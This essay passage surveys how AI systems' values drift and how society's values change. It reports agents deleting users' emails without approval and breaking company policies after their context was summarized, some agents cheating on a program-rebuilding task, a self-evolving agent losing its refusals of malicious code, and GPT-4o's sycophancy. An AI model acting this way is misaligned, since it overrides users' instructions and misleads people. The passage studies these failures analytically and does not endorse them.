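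The next stage of training, preference optimization, usually changed much less. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. In the standard datasets, both answers tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style, so training on them does little to change the model's own position. In one exception, a method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite positions, a popular method called direct preference optimization produced large shifts, while an older method with a strong penalty for departing from the original model produced almost none.

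These findings fit the GPT-4o episode. Training on user ratings will not change a model's values if the ratings reflect only style, but it will if users consistently prefer to hear that they are right. The findings also imply that a developer who replaces the example conversations to make a model more helpful may accidentally change its positions on public issues.

### Rules that disappear from the context

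A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When an agent's work outgrows this limit, the software running the agent usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues working without that rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a test inbox for *Lost in Context Compaction* after press reports that an agent had deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarized. Afterwards, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the instruction was repeated after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction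 was the main cause but probably not the only one.

Losing a rule matters less when the model would follow it anyway. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or spending more than $100, and general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was available. After the conversation was summarized, violations rose to 50% for company policies but by only about 6 percentage points for safety norms. Training has already taught most models to avoid obvious harms, whereas a company's own policies exist only in the text it provides.

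Chen also found that the summary mattered more than the agent that worked from it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used summaries written by a DeepSeek model. Across the main experiments, agents never broke a rule that an independent check had found in the summary. But the summaries were deliberately short. When they were limited to 300 words, 88% of rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words, so the overall rate of violations depends heavily on the length limit, which the operator controls.

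How often this happens in practice is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of users' side instructions on average, but they created most of their long contexts by joining unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real programming sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. The two studies also used different models, so realism alone may not explain the gap. Even in the real sessions, summaries dropped 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6% of those about what to build. Many instructions that protect a value, such as "do not touch the customer database", are about what to leave alone.

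Good performance can hide the loss of rules from the summaries of an agent's work. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, while software periodically summarized their work. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted nearly two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The frequency of summaries barely affected the newer models' scores, because these models could reread their unfinished programs from disk. The lost rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

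Longer-term changes in agents with fixed weights have been studied less. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that rewrote their own instructions and memory while they worked through different kinds of task. With one method, an agent first learned to ask users for missing information and improved by 15.5 points. It then practised tasks in which unnecessary questions counted as mistakes, and lost 13 of those points. The agent lost accuracy rather than a value, but a habit of asking for consent could disappear in the same way if later work rewarded speed.

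*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects in groups of agents that work together over hundreds of interactions, including a fall in the task success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come entirely from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled how agents might behave. They depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that deployed systems deteriorate at this rate.

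### When a lower score means a lost value

Of all the systems in these studies, SE-Agent comes closest to disembodying a value. It at first refused nearly every request for malicious code, but notes it had written itself reduced that to little more than half. Whether it lost the value or only served it less well depends on how many failures one accepts. The agent with the combined answers is a weaker case, since it refused barely a third of such requests even before its workflow changed. The small models trained on mathematics clearly drifted, but they did not disembody anything in the narrow sense because engineers had retrained them.

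Lost instructions are a different problem. The agents still followed the rules they could see, so they were still disposed to obey. But the system around them never properly embodied respect for users' instructions in long tasks, because its designers had let it discard those instructions. The distinction doesn't help a user whose emails are gone, but it affects the remedy. The fault lies in the summary that dropped the instructions, and retraining the model would be an expensive way to fix it.

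A lower refusal score may not mean that a model has become worse. A model that refuses to explain how vaccines work because the question mentions a virus would become more useful if it refused less. Tests that contain only harmful requests cannot distinguish this improvement from a loss of caution. Most of the studies also used other language models to judge the answers, usually with some checks by people or a second model, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

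The largest gap in the evidence concerns systems in ordinary use. Apart from the real programming sessions, these experiments took place on test benches, and even the sessions show only which instructions disappeared, not whether anyone was harmed. None of the studies followed a product for months after its release and compared its behaviour with its behaviour at launch. Cursor's and OpenAI's accounts of their own mistakes describe drift in deployed products, but companies can report only the problems they notice, and they choose which of those to publish. The studies establish that drift happens and that it affects some values much more than others. They do not provide a rate for deployed systems, and the small number of published cases does not show that the rate is low.

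## What it means for society's values to change

The experiments on drift compared systems with a fixed standard, such as refusing requests for malicious code. A system can pass every such test and still become unacceptable if people's standards change. Judging how serious this problem is requires knowing what it means for a value to change.

### Five kinds of change

In 2018 van de Poel proposed a taxonomy of value change for designers. It has five types, which van de Poel restated in 2024 and van der Weij and colleagues illustrated with examples:

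1. A new value emerges, as sustainability did for energy technology in the second half of the twentieth century.
2. An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. People valued health long before wind turbines existed, but the designers of turbines did not consider it until studies found that the noise could harm the mental health of people living nearby.
3. Priorities shift, as they did in car design when the safety of cyclists and pedestrians gained weight.
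4. People understand a value differently. When Google tried out Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, people felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Privacy could no longer mean only control over information, because it also concerned the space that people shared.
5. People translate a value into different requirements. The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens, so farmers had to house the birds differently, even if animal welfare meant the same as before and mattered no more.

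Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualization, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which turns it into norms and design requirements for a particular context. The two standards that led to opposite verdicts on Amsterdam's welfare model are different conceptions of fairness. A city that kept one of them but cut the permitted gap between groups from five percentage points to two would change only the specification. New materials can also change the specification alone. A plastic ship needs different safety requirements from a steel one, although safety means the same thing for both.

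The types of value change overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that the shift in car design could also count as a new specification of safety, which now covers bystanders as well as occupants. Which type it is depends on how abstractly one describes the value. An engineer has to protect pedestrians either way, but the choice of description would greatly affect any attempt to count value changes.

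Van de Poel concluded that designers should make technology adaptable, flexible and robust. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) repeats this advice for chatbots.

### What people value and what is valuable

Sustainability may count as a new value either because people only recently began to care about it or because it only recently began to matter. A descriptive account of value change explains why people came to hold different values, while a normative account addresses whether the change was good and whether what is valuable can itself change.

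Van de Poel argues that these accounts are largely independent. A historian might show that a society came to accept child labour because its factories needed cheap workers, which would explain the change without justifying it. Someone judging such a change can reach four verdicts: it brought people's values closer to what is morally valuable (progress), it took them further away (regress), it was morally neutral, or there is too much uncertainty to judge. Van de Poel expects uncertainty with some new technologies because they create situations nobody has experienced.

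Designers need both kinds of account. People's values affect whether they will use or resist a technology, but a technology that people accept is not always morally acceptable.

### Personal values and social values

Even those who only want to describe value change disagree about what a value is. Many psychologists regard values as stable parts of personality. In Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, all people share ten basic values and differ only in how they rank them. If Schwartz is right, no new value can emerge, and the rise of sustainability was a shift in priorities among values that people already had. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so a society's values change mostly as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found that values also change later in life, for example after migration, education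 or a terrorist attack.

Sociologists are more likely to regard values as something a group shares. A member who disagrees with a social value still has to consider it, because others expect people to respect it and may punish those who don't. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes what a person believes is good from what that person believes others think is good. A social norm can rest entirely on beliefs about what others think, even if those beliefs are false.

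Suppose everyone in an office answers emails at night. Each of them dislikes the practice but thinks the others approve of it and would resent anyone who stopped. Because nobody raises the subject, they never discover that they agree. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. Her example is female genital cutting, which remains widespread in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys find little support for it. In Yemen, however, more people supported the practice (41%) than followed it (22.6%). Bicchieri was writing about norms, but van de Poel thinks a similar argument applies to values.

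Pluralistic ignorance is a problem for any system that learns values from behaviour. An assistant trained on the office's emails would learn to send messages at night, even though an anonymous survey would show that nobody wanted them. Pluralistic ignorance also means that a social value can collapse quickly once people learn what the others think, without anyone changing their mind about what is good.

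The speed of value change matters because AI systems are short-lived. Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures, claimed that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. At that rate, value change would be a problem for the owners of a power station but hardly for a developer who replaces its chatbot every few months. But some changes are much faster. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) cites research on the COVID-19 pandemic, when health and safety at first became more important relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, before this shift partly reversed. Google Glass prompted new ideas about privacy soon after its introduction in 2013. Developers of AI systems should therefore worry more about changes in how people rank, understand and apply their existing values than about wholly new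 ones.

### Desires and moral facts

Whether values themselves can change, and not only people's opinions about them, depends on what values are. Van de Poel compares two kinds of theory. According to desire-based theories, things are valuable because people desire them, or would under suitable conditions. According to realist theories, some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks, much as a mountain has a height whether or not anyone has measured it.

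Desire-based theories easily allow values to change, because desires change, but they have trouble judging the change. If whatever people wanted was valuable, discrimination would become valuable in a society that came to want it, and nobody could call this regress. Most defenders of the theory therefore count only certain desires, such as those people would have if fully informed. Another option is to count second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but want even more not to want it. This rules out some bad desires but not all, since a racist may be content with their racist desires.

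The philosopher Graham Oddie examined a further refinement. People care about each other, so they have reason to adjust their desires towards those of others, and a group may come to share the same desires. Suppose Ann wants the house at 18°C and Ben wants it at 24°C. If each gives the other's wishes as much weight as their own, they both settle on 21°C. But if Ben cares only about himself, he stays at 24 while Ann moves to 21, then 22.5, then 23.25, until the desire they share is the egoist's. Oddie concludes that some part of value cannot be reduced to desire, and van de Poel agrees that purely desire-based theories are bound to be an unsatisfactory basis for moral judgement.

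Realists can easily distinguish progress from regress, because their standard does not depend on what anyone wants. But they have difficulty explaining how the standard itself could change. Many believe that things are valuable because of intrinsic properties that cannot change. They would have to say that sustainability had always mattered and that people were slow to notice. Realists also need to explain how people find out what is valuable, and why knowing it would motivate them to act.

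Van de Poel does not think either theory fits the findings of social science much better than the other. Desire-based theories seem closer, because most social scientists also locate values in people's minds. But many psychologists regard values as beliefs, not desires, and people often think of their own values as objectively true.

### Value change as a change in justified belief

Van de Poel himself suggests understanding values as beliefs about what is good. A change in values is then a change in beliefs, and it is justified when people have good reason for their new beliefs, such as new information or experience. What is really valuable may stay the same, as realists hold, but this makes little difference to designers, who can only work with what they have most reason to believe is valuable.

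This explains the wind turbine case well. When people complained about the noise, designers learned something about turbines that they could hardly have learned before people lived beside them, but health did not become more valuable. It also explains why technology so often leads to value change, because using technology gives people experiences they could not have had otherwise.

The suggestion is less helpful when people have the same information and still disagree, for instance about how much privacy to give up for public health. Showing that one of their beliefs is better justified requires a moral argument as well as evidence, and van de Poel does not say what would make such an argument succeed.

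Van de Poel's main example is the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands around 1963. Sexual morality there was conservative at the time and became far more liberal over the following decades. To explain this change, he follows the sociologist Raymond Boudon, who held that a good explanation deals with one particular change, traces it to the actions of individuals, and shows how those actions made sense in their situation.

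The pill allowed casual sex with fewer consequences, as condoms had for centuries, but it also made doctors more willing to prescribe contraceptives. Dutch general practitioners had been reluctant to prescribe the existing ones because they often failed, and the doctors did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. They had no such objection to the pill, which was very reliable. Women could also take it for medical reasons, or without any plan to have sex, which made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of women in the Netherlands were using it. Many people's private values had probably begun to shift before the pill arrived, so it partly helped them act on values they already held. Unexpectedly, the abortion rate barely changed, perhaps because people who could plan their pregnancies became less willing to accept accidental ones.

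Van de Poel does not judge whether the new morality was better, but he doubts that what is morally acceptable changed, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. This seems too quick, because one reason to disapprove of sex outside marriage was the risk of a child whom nobody could support, and the pill greatly reduced that risk. People who disapproved for this reason had good grounds to relax the rule, even if they cared about children as much as ever. In the taxonomy's terms, they kept the value and translated it into a different norm. But people who objected on religious grounds had learned nothing relevant to their objection. The sexual revolution may therefore have included some changes of belief that the new facts justified and some that they did not.

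Boudon's approach implies that there are no general laws of value change, only mechanisms that operate in some cases. This limits how well anyone can predict how values will change. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), the participating designers consistently struggled to anticipate how values might shift as a system reached new users and situations.

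### Values as tools for solving moral problems

Van de Poel and Kudina offer a different account, based on the work of the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. They regard values as tools for handling moral problems. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and partly share them with others.

Dewey thought that moral inquiry begins when people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. They use their existing values to identify the problem, evaluate it and look for a solution. They then try the solution, and use their values again to judge whether it has worked and to justify it to others. If the old values do not help, people may have to reinterpret them or develop new ones.

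In an example from Van de Poel and Kudina, Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and would like all four, but she also believes in sharing. She decides that a fair division should reflect how hungry they are, and takes three. If she reinterprets fairness only for this lunch, Van de Poel and Kudina call the change value dynamism. If many people in many situations come to understand fairness as distribution according to need, it is value adaptation. If a society with no idea of fairness learned to share after repeated quarrels over food, it would be value emergence.

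Real cases are harder to classify. Van de Poel and Kudina treat the right to be forgotten online, which became part of European law in 2014, as value adaptation. But a British law of 1974 already let people stop disclosing some criminal convictions, so the internet may only have required a new balance between old values. They treat sustainability as value emergence, although the term dates from 1713, when Germans used it to discuss replenishing forests.

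According to van de Poel and Kudina, values change mainly because new kinds of situation arise, and less because people's beliefs or desires change. This is hard to reconcile with van de Poel's suggestion, published the same year, that value change is a change of belief. Perhaps new situations cause the new beliefs. But the two accounts still imply different tests of whether a change is justified. If value change is a change of belief, the test is whether people have good reason for the new belief, whereas if it is a response to a new situation, the test is whether the new value helps to solve the problem that situation raises. The second test might justify a cruel value that solved a problem for the people in power while others suffered in silence. A pragmatist could reply that the problem remains as long as anyone suffers from it, but this assumes that everyone's suffering counts, which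 is itself a value.

*Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022), a short summary of the article, applies the account to AI. It describes explainability as a "(somewhat) new value" that arose in response to opaque machine learning.

The account fits the beginning of this story. Someone whose application a neural network has rejected may feel wronged without being able to say why, because nobody can give the reasons for the decision. Transparency seems relevant but is not specific enough, because an authority could publish every weight in the network without helping the applicant understand the decision. People therefore needed to ask for an explanation they could follow.

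It is less clear that a new value emerged. Judges had to give reasons for their decisions long before there were computers, so explainability may be an old value that people have adapted to machines. It may not even be a value in its own right. If explanations matter only because they help people discover unfairness and challenge mistakes, explainability is one of the requirements opaque systems must meet to be fair and accountable. Van de Poel and Kudina could answer that Dewey regarded every end as a means to some further end, so a value can serve other values and still be a value, but then almost any useful design requirement would count as a value.

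The classification has practical consequences. If explainability is valuable for its own sake, something is lost whenever a decision goes unexplained. If it is only a means to fairness and accountability, an authority might achieve these just as well by letting people ask a human official to decide their case again.

The pragmatist account is also limited when systems are opaque, because inquiry begins only when somebody feels that something is wrong. The Dutch tax authorities kept their childcare-benefit model secret, and parents who did not know it had scored them could not object to the score. Some moral problems may therefore produce no new values for years, because the people affected do not know about them.

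### The co-production critique

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea that designers can embed values in AI. They argue that a program is a series of zeros and ones, while a value is a social notion that people have to interpret, so nobody can put a value inside a program. They also object that talk of embedding treats values as fixed, although people keep reinterpreting them. For example, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people came to see it as requiring doctors to get patients' consent before experimenting on them. Johnson and Verdicchio prefer to say that technology and society produce each other, a view known as co-production. On this view, values remain in people, who attribute them to a system when they interpret its effects.

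Their main example comes from a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. Each time a user loaded a page, a social network's algorithm held an auction and chose an advertisement based on the advertisers' bids and how likely the user was to click. The job advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because companies selling products prize young women as an audience, which made it cost more to show them an advertisement. The bias resulted from the algorithm together with the advertisers' bids and the social stereotypes behind them, so someone who looked only for prejudice in the code would not have found it.

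The example shows why it is important to examine the whole system, but design still matters. The network could have changed the result by changing the code, for instance by reserving an equal share of the displays for women.

Johnson and Verdicchio also criticize van de Poel directly for leaving it unclear whether he thinks values are in the code. His notion of embodied value does not require them to be there. A dike embodies safety, for example, although safety is not one of its physical parts. When he applies the notion to whole sociotechnical systems, he looks at AI the way Johnson and Verdicchio recommend.

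Their objection to treating values as fixed is stronger, but the pragmatist account largely answers it. Van de Poel and Kudina agree that people revise their values as they deal with new technology. Kudina's *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* describes values as evolving together with people, technologies and their cultural setting. Some AI research takes a similar view. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents.

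Co-production also has a weakness, because Johnson and Verdicchio define a value as whatever a person or group regards as important. They can explain how people came to see the job advertising as biased, but their definition gives them no basis for saying they were right. They would need van de Poel's distinction between what people value and what they have good reason to value.

Even under the pragmatist account, a system that has not changed may seem to have drifted if people reinterpret fairness while it is in use. Its operators can avoid this confusion by writing down which interpretation they are using, testing the system against it, and reconsidering the interpretation separately. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that no one could determine this choice of interpretation by reading the code.

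## Which changes should count, and who decides

An operator that reconsiders its interpretation of fairness has to decide which changes in people's views to act on. If it adjusts the system whenever people give a different answer, it will often be reacting to tiredness or inattention, but if it never does, the system will eventually serve views that people have abandoned for good reasons. A careless answer and a reasoned change of mind can look identical in the data, since both can appear as someone choosing A last week and B today.

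### How often people reverse their moral judgements

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how stable such choices are. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features. Some were medical, such as the years of life the patient would gain and the chance of the body rejecting the kidney. Others included the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and how much the patient drank before falling ill.

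Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognize the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed answers from the 404 who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

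The first measure, response stability, concerns a single comparison:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the comparison}}$$

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, when the person chose each patient equally often. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. People who considered more features changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide, though the link with time was modest.

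Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals are not just random noise, because they depend on how people deliberate. But that dependence doesn't show that people had reasons for changing their answers. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving will reverse more often than someone with a clear favourite, even if a passing distraction causes each reversal.

The second measure, model stability, concerns the rule behind the answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted a person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how much more often the predictions agreed than they would by chance:

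$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.7. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the disagreement is probably estimation error, because each model estimated the importance of eight features from only 60 choices.

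The researchers divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature they found most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also simplified their decisions, but started by using more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
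| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The table divides people at the medians, so it shows who was steadier than whom but not how many people are unstable in absolute terms.

The same pattern can also have opposite explanations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and wanted to finish, or they may have worked out, after dozens of choices, what mattered most to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same. People who kept changing how much weight they gave each feature may have had no settled view yet, or judged each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of learning values from choices, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

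Less stable people are harder for AI to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on individual participants' answers. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was less stable on both measures than for the group that was more stable on both. A small language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

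Part of this loss is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently on different days. But errors also increased over time. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session became less accurate as later answers came in, for three of the four training sessions. Pure noise would make a model inaccurate from the start but not steadily worse, so some people's way of choosing probably did shift, for good reasons or bad.

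These findings provide little evidence about change across a society. The participants were laypeople who made hypothetical choices over a couple of weeks. Individual reversals can also cancel out. If 500 people favour patient A and 500 favour patient B, and 50 in each group switch, a tenth of the people have changed their answer but the totals are the same. Conversely, a society's values can change as one generation replaces another, even if nobody changes their mind. The study's main lesson for operators is not to treat a single round of questions as a record of what people value.

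### Choosing between earlier and later views

Suppose a transplant centre trains an advisory program on the judgements of one of its doctors, Maria. In January she gives a kidney to a patient who never drank, ahead of a former heavy drinker who would gain more years of life from it. In June she sees the same two descriptions and chooses the former drinker. The centre has to decide which judgement the program should follow.

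The simplest rule is to follow the latest view, and some training methods already give recent choices more weight. This works well if Maria has read new research showing that former drinkers do as well as other patients after a transplant, but badly if she made the June choice at the end of a night shift.

If the program follows Maria's earlier view, judgements she makes when tired in June won't affect it. This rule is most attractive when people choose to bind themselves, as when a gambler asks an assistant today to refuse to place bets tomorrow. But Maria made no such commitment. Her January view has priority only because the centre happened to collect its data then. If she has since learned something relevant, the program will keep repeating a judgement she now considers mistaken.

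The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), considers how a person should make decisions when their values change over a lifetime. His answer is to combine the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. For an option $x$, this gives

$$V(x) = w_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}}(x) + w_{\text{present}}\,u_{\text{present}}(x) + w_{\text{future}}\,u_{\text{future}}(x)$$

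where each $u$ is how much that self values the option, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Maria favoured the patient who never drank by 6 points in January, favours the former drinker by 2 points in June, and will probably favour the former drinker by 4 points next year. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the former drinker wins by 1 point. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the other patient wins by 0.8. The weights decide the case, so whoever sets them needs a reason for choosing one set over the other.

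Averaging makes sense if Maria was not mistaken at either time and has come to care more about years of life. It makes less sense if her January view rested on a false belief about former drinkers, because the average then preserves part of the error. Averaging also requires predicting her future values.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is cautious about predictions of what people will come to value. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage also warns against models privately deciding what a future society should choose. On this view, a model can ask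 people to reconsider because of values it predicts they will hold, but it cannot overrule them on that basis.

The remaining rule is to follow only changes that new information or experience supports. This fits van de Poel's suggestion that a value change is justified when the new belief is justified. The program should follow Maria's June view if research on transplants changed her mind, but keep her January view if she was tired. This rule works better in this example than the other three, but it requires knowing why she changed her mind, which her choices do not show. The centre would have to ask her, and people sometimes invent reasons for choices they made on impulse.

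The rule also favors earlier views. Maria's January choice may have come from a prejudice against people who drink, which she recognized in June after thinking it over. A strict version of the rule would keep the prejudice because she had no new facts or experience. A better rule would also count careful reflection, and would require as good a justification for keeping an old view as for adopting a new one. If Maria just cares more about years of life than she used to, and can defend both views equally well, this rule gives no answer, and averaging is more useful.

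The centre can at least filter out most of the noise. Once Maria is rested, it could show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people. The centre could also repeat some questions within a single session to measure how often its doctors reverse their answers when their values have had no time to change. If they reverse 10% of their answers within an hour and 12% after six months, most of the later reversals are probably noise.

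### Who should judge a change

However careful Maria's judgement is, it is only her own, and other doctors and the patients may disagree. Van de Poel asks whether there can be ethical experts who judge value changes, or whether this should always be a participatory or democratic process, but leaves the question open.

Experts should judge the factual part of a change. Transplant doctors know whether former drinkers do worse after a transplant, and a public vote could not settle that. But their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether a parent should get an organ before someone without children. Moral philosophers may be better at noticing bad arguments for either answer, although they also disagree about which answer is right.

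Affected people notice harms that experts miss, as the neighbours of wind turbines did. But in kidney allocation, every patient on the waiting list is affected, and moving one up the list moves another down. If each patient votes for the rule that helps them most, the largest group wins, even if its rule is unfair. It is also hard to identify everyone affected, because people who will need a kidney in ten years have an interest in the rule too, and most of them don't yet know they will need one.

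Elected bodies have the authority to bind people who disagree, and they can force a whole industry to change, as the European Union did when it banned battery cages. Voters can also remove their members. But legislation is slow, and no parliament represents all the users of a chatbot available in a hundred countries. Majorities can also neglect minorities, and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal happened under an elected government.

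A company can act fastest and usually knows its system best. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But companies profit from some answers more than others, and outsiders cannot vote their managers out. Dissatisfied users can at least switch to another system, but someone whose employer or landlord relies on the system often cannot avoid it.

Who should decide therefore depends on the change. A company can repair a system that has drifted from a standard nobody disputes. When a change creates winners and losers, as a new rule for allocating kidneys would, the company is a poor judge. An elected body that has heard from experts and affected people has a much better claim to decide. Many changes to a chatbot fall between these cases because they are too small for a parliament to discuss but still affect millions of people.

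One proposal is to focus on how decisions are made instead of who should make them. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process rather than a fixed set of human values. They accept that people will continue to hold different values. The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about an outcome may still agree on how to decide it, as the losers of an election usually accept the result.

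Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. A small vote shows why this matters. Suppose three members of a hospital committee have to choose the most important criterion for allocating kidneys, and rank the options as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
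|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Years of life gained | Time on the waiting list | Dependent children |
| Ben | Time on the waiting list | Dependent children | Years of life gained |
| Carla | Dependent children | Years of life gained | Time on the waiting list |

Most members prefer years of life to waiting time, most prefer waiting time to children, and most prefer children to years of life. If the committee first votes between years of life and waiting time, years of life wins but then loses to children. If it first votes between waiting time and children, waiting time wins but then loses to years of life. The members have equal votes and vote honestly, yet the order of the votes determines which patients receive kidneys. Großmann cites more general results showing that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement for combining people's values.

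The objection shows that a fair process is not neutral, but it does not refute the proposal. A disagreement about the order of votes is narrower than one about whose life to save, and a committee can settle the order by drawing lots before anyone knows who will benefit. Disagreements about who may take part are harder to settle, because excluding a group can determine the result as surely as the order of votes can.

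### How companies revise their published values

Companies currently make most of these decisions for chatbots. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them. The companies acknowledge that their models may not have the intended values stated in these documents.

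OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone in the company can propose a change, and that a group from various departments approves the final text. Revisions usually respond to public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its policies, or new capabilities and products. OpenAI wants to be able to revise the document without making it "an unstable moving target". The transplant centre also has to avoid both reacting to noise and becoming out of date.

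Publishing the document makes revisions easier to judge, because outsiders can compare versions. Großmann points out that if nobody has specified a system's intended behaviour in advance, its developer can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. A published, dated document makes this harder, at least for behaviour it covers clearly.

#### The public-input exercise of 2025

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views on model behaviour. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might disagree, and explained their choices. They did this without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time.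 Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. It measures agreement with an AI model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since people in the kidney study reversed up to a fifth of their answers to the harder comparisons. A single round of ranking cannot distinguish a considered objection from an answer the person would later reverse.

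OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and the company decided which to adopt through an internal review. Proposals to change the rules with the highest authority were less likely to succeed, so the public had most influence over defaults that users could already change. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified its wording on political content, declined to let its models produce political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants had supported allowing both tailored political content and erotica.

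Rejecting a popular proposal can be reasonable. The participants judged each request in isolation, and a single tailored political message looks harmless, but OpenAI also considered what might happen if people used its models to produce such messages on a massive scale. If new information can justify changing a value, it can also justify overruling people who lacked it. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted its reasons or recognized their own views in the amendments. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the exercise, along with the concern that such a heavily automated process may not make the results legitimate enough.

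#### The Model Spec of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also explains how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what people want, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style.

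Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the fundamental prohibitions had not changed and the order in which models obey OpenAI, developers and users was essentially the same. But the principle that models should control the side effects of their actions is no longer among the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI's general reason for the revision does not obviously support this change, since limiting side effects would seem to matter more if models are taking more consequential actions. The change may make little practical difference, because users could already authorize such effects, according to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted.

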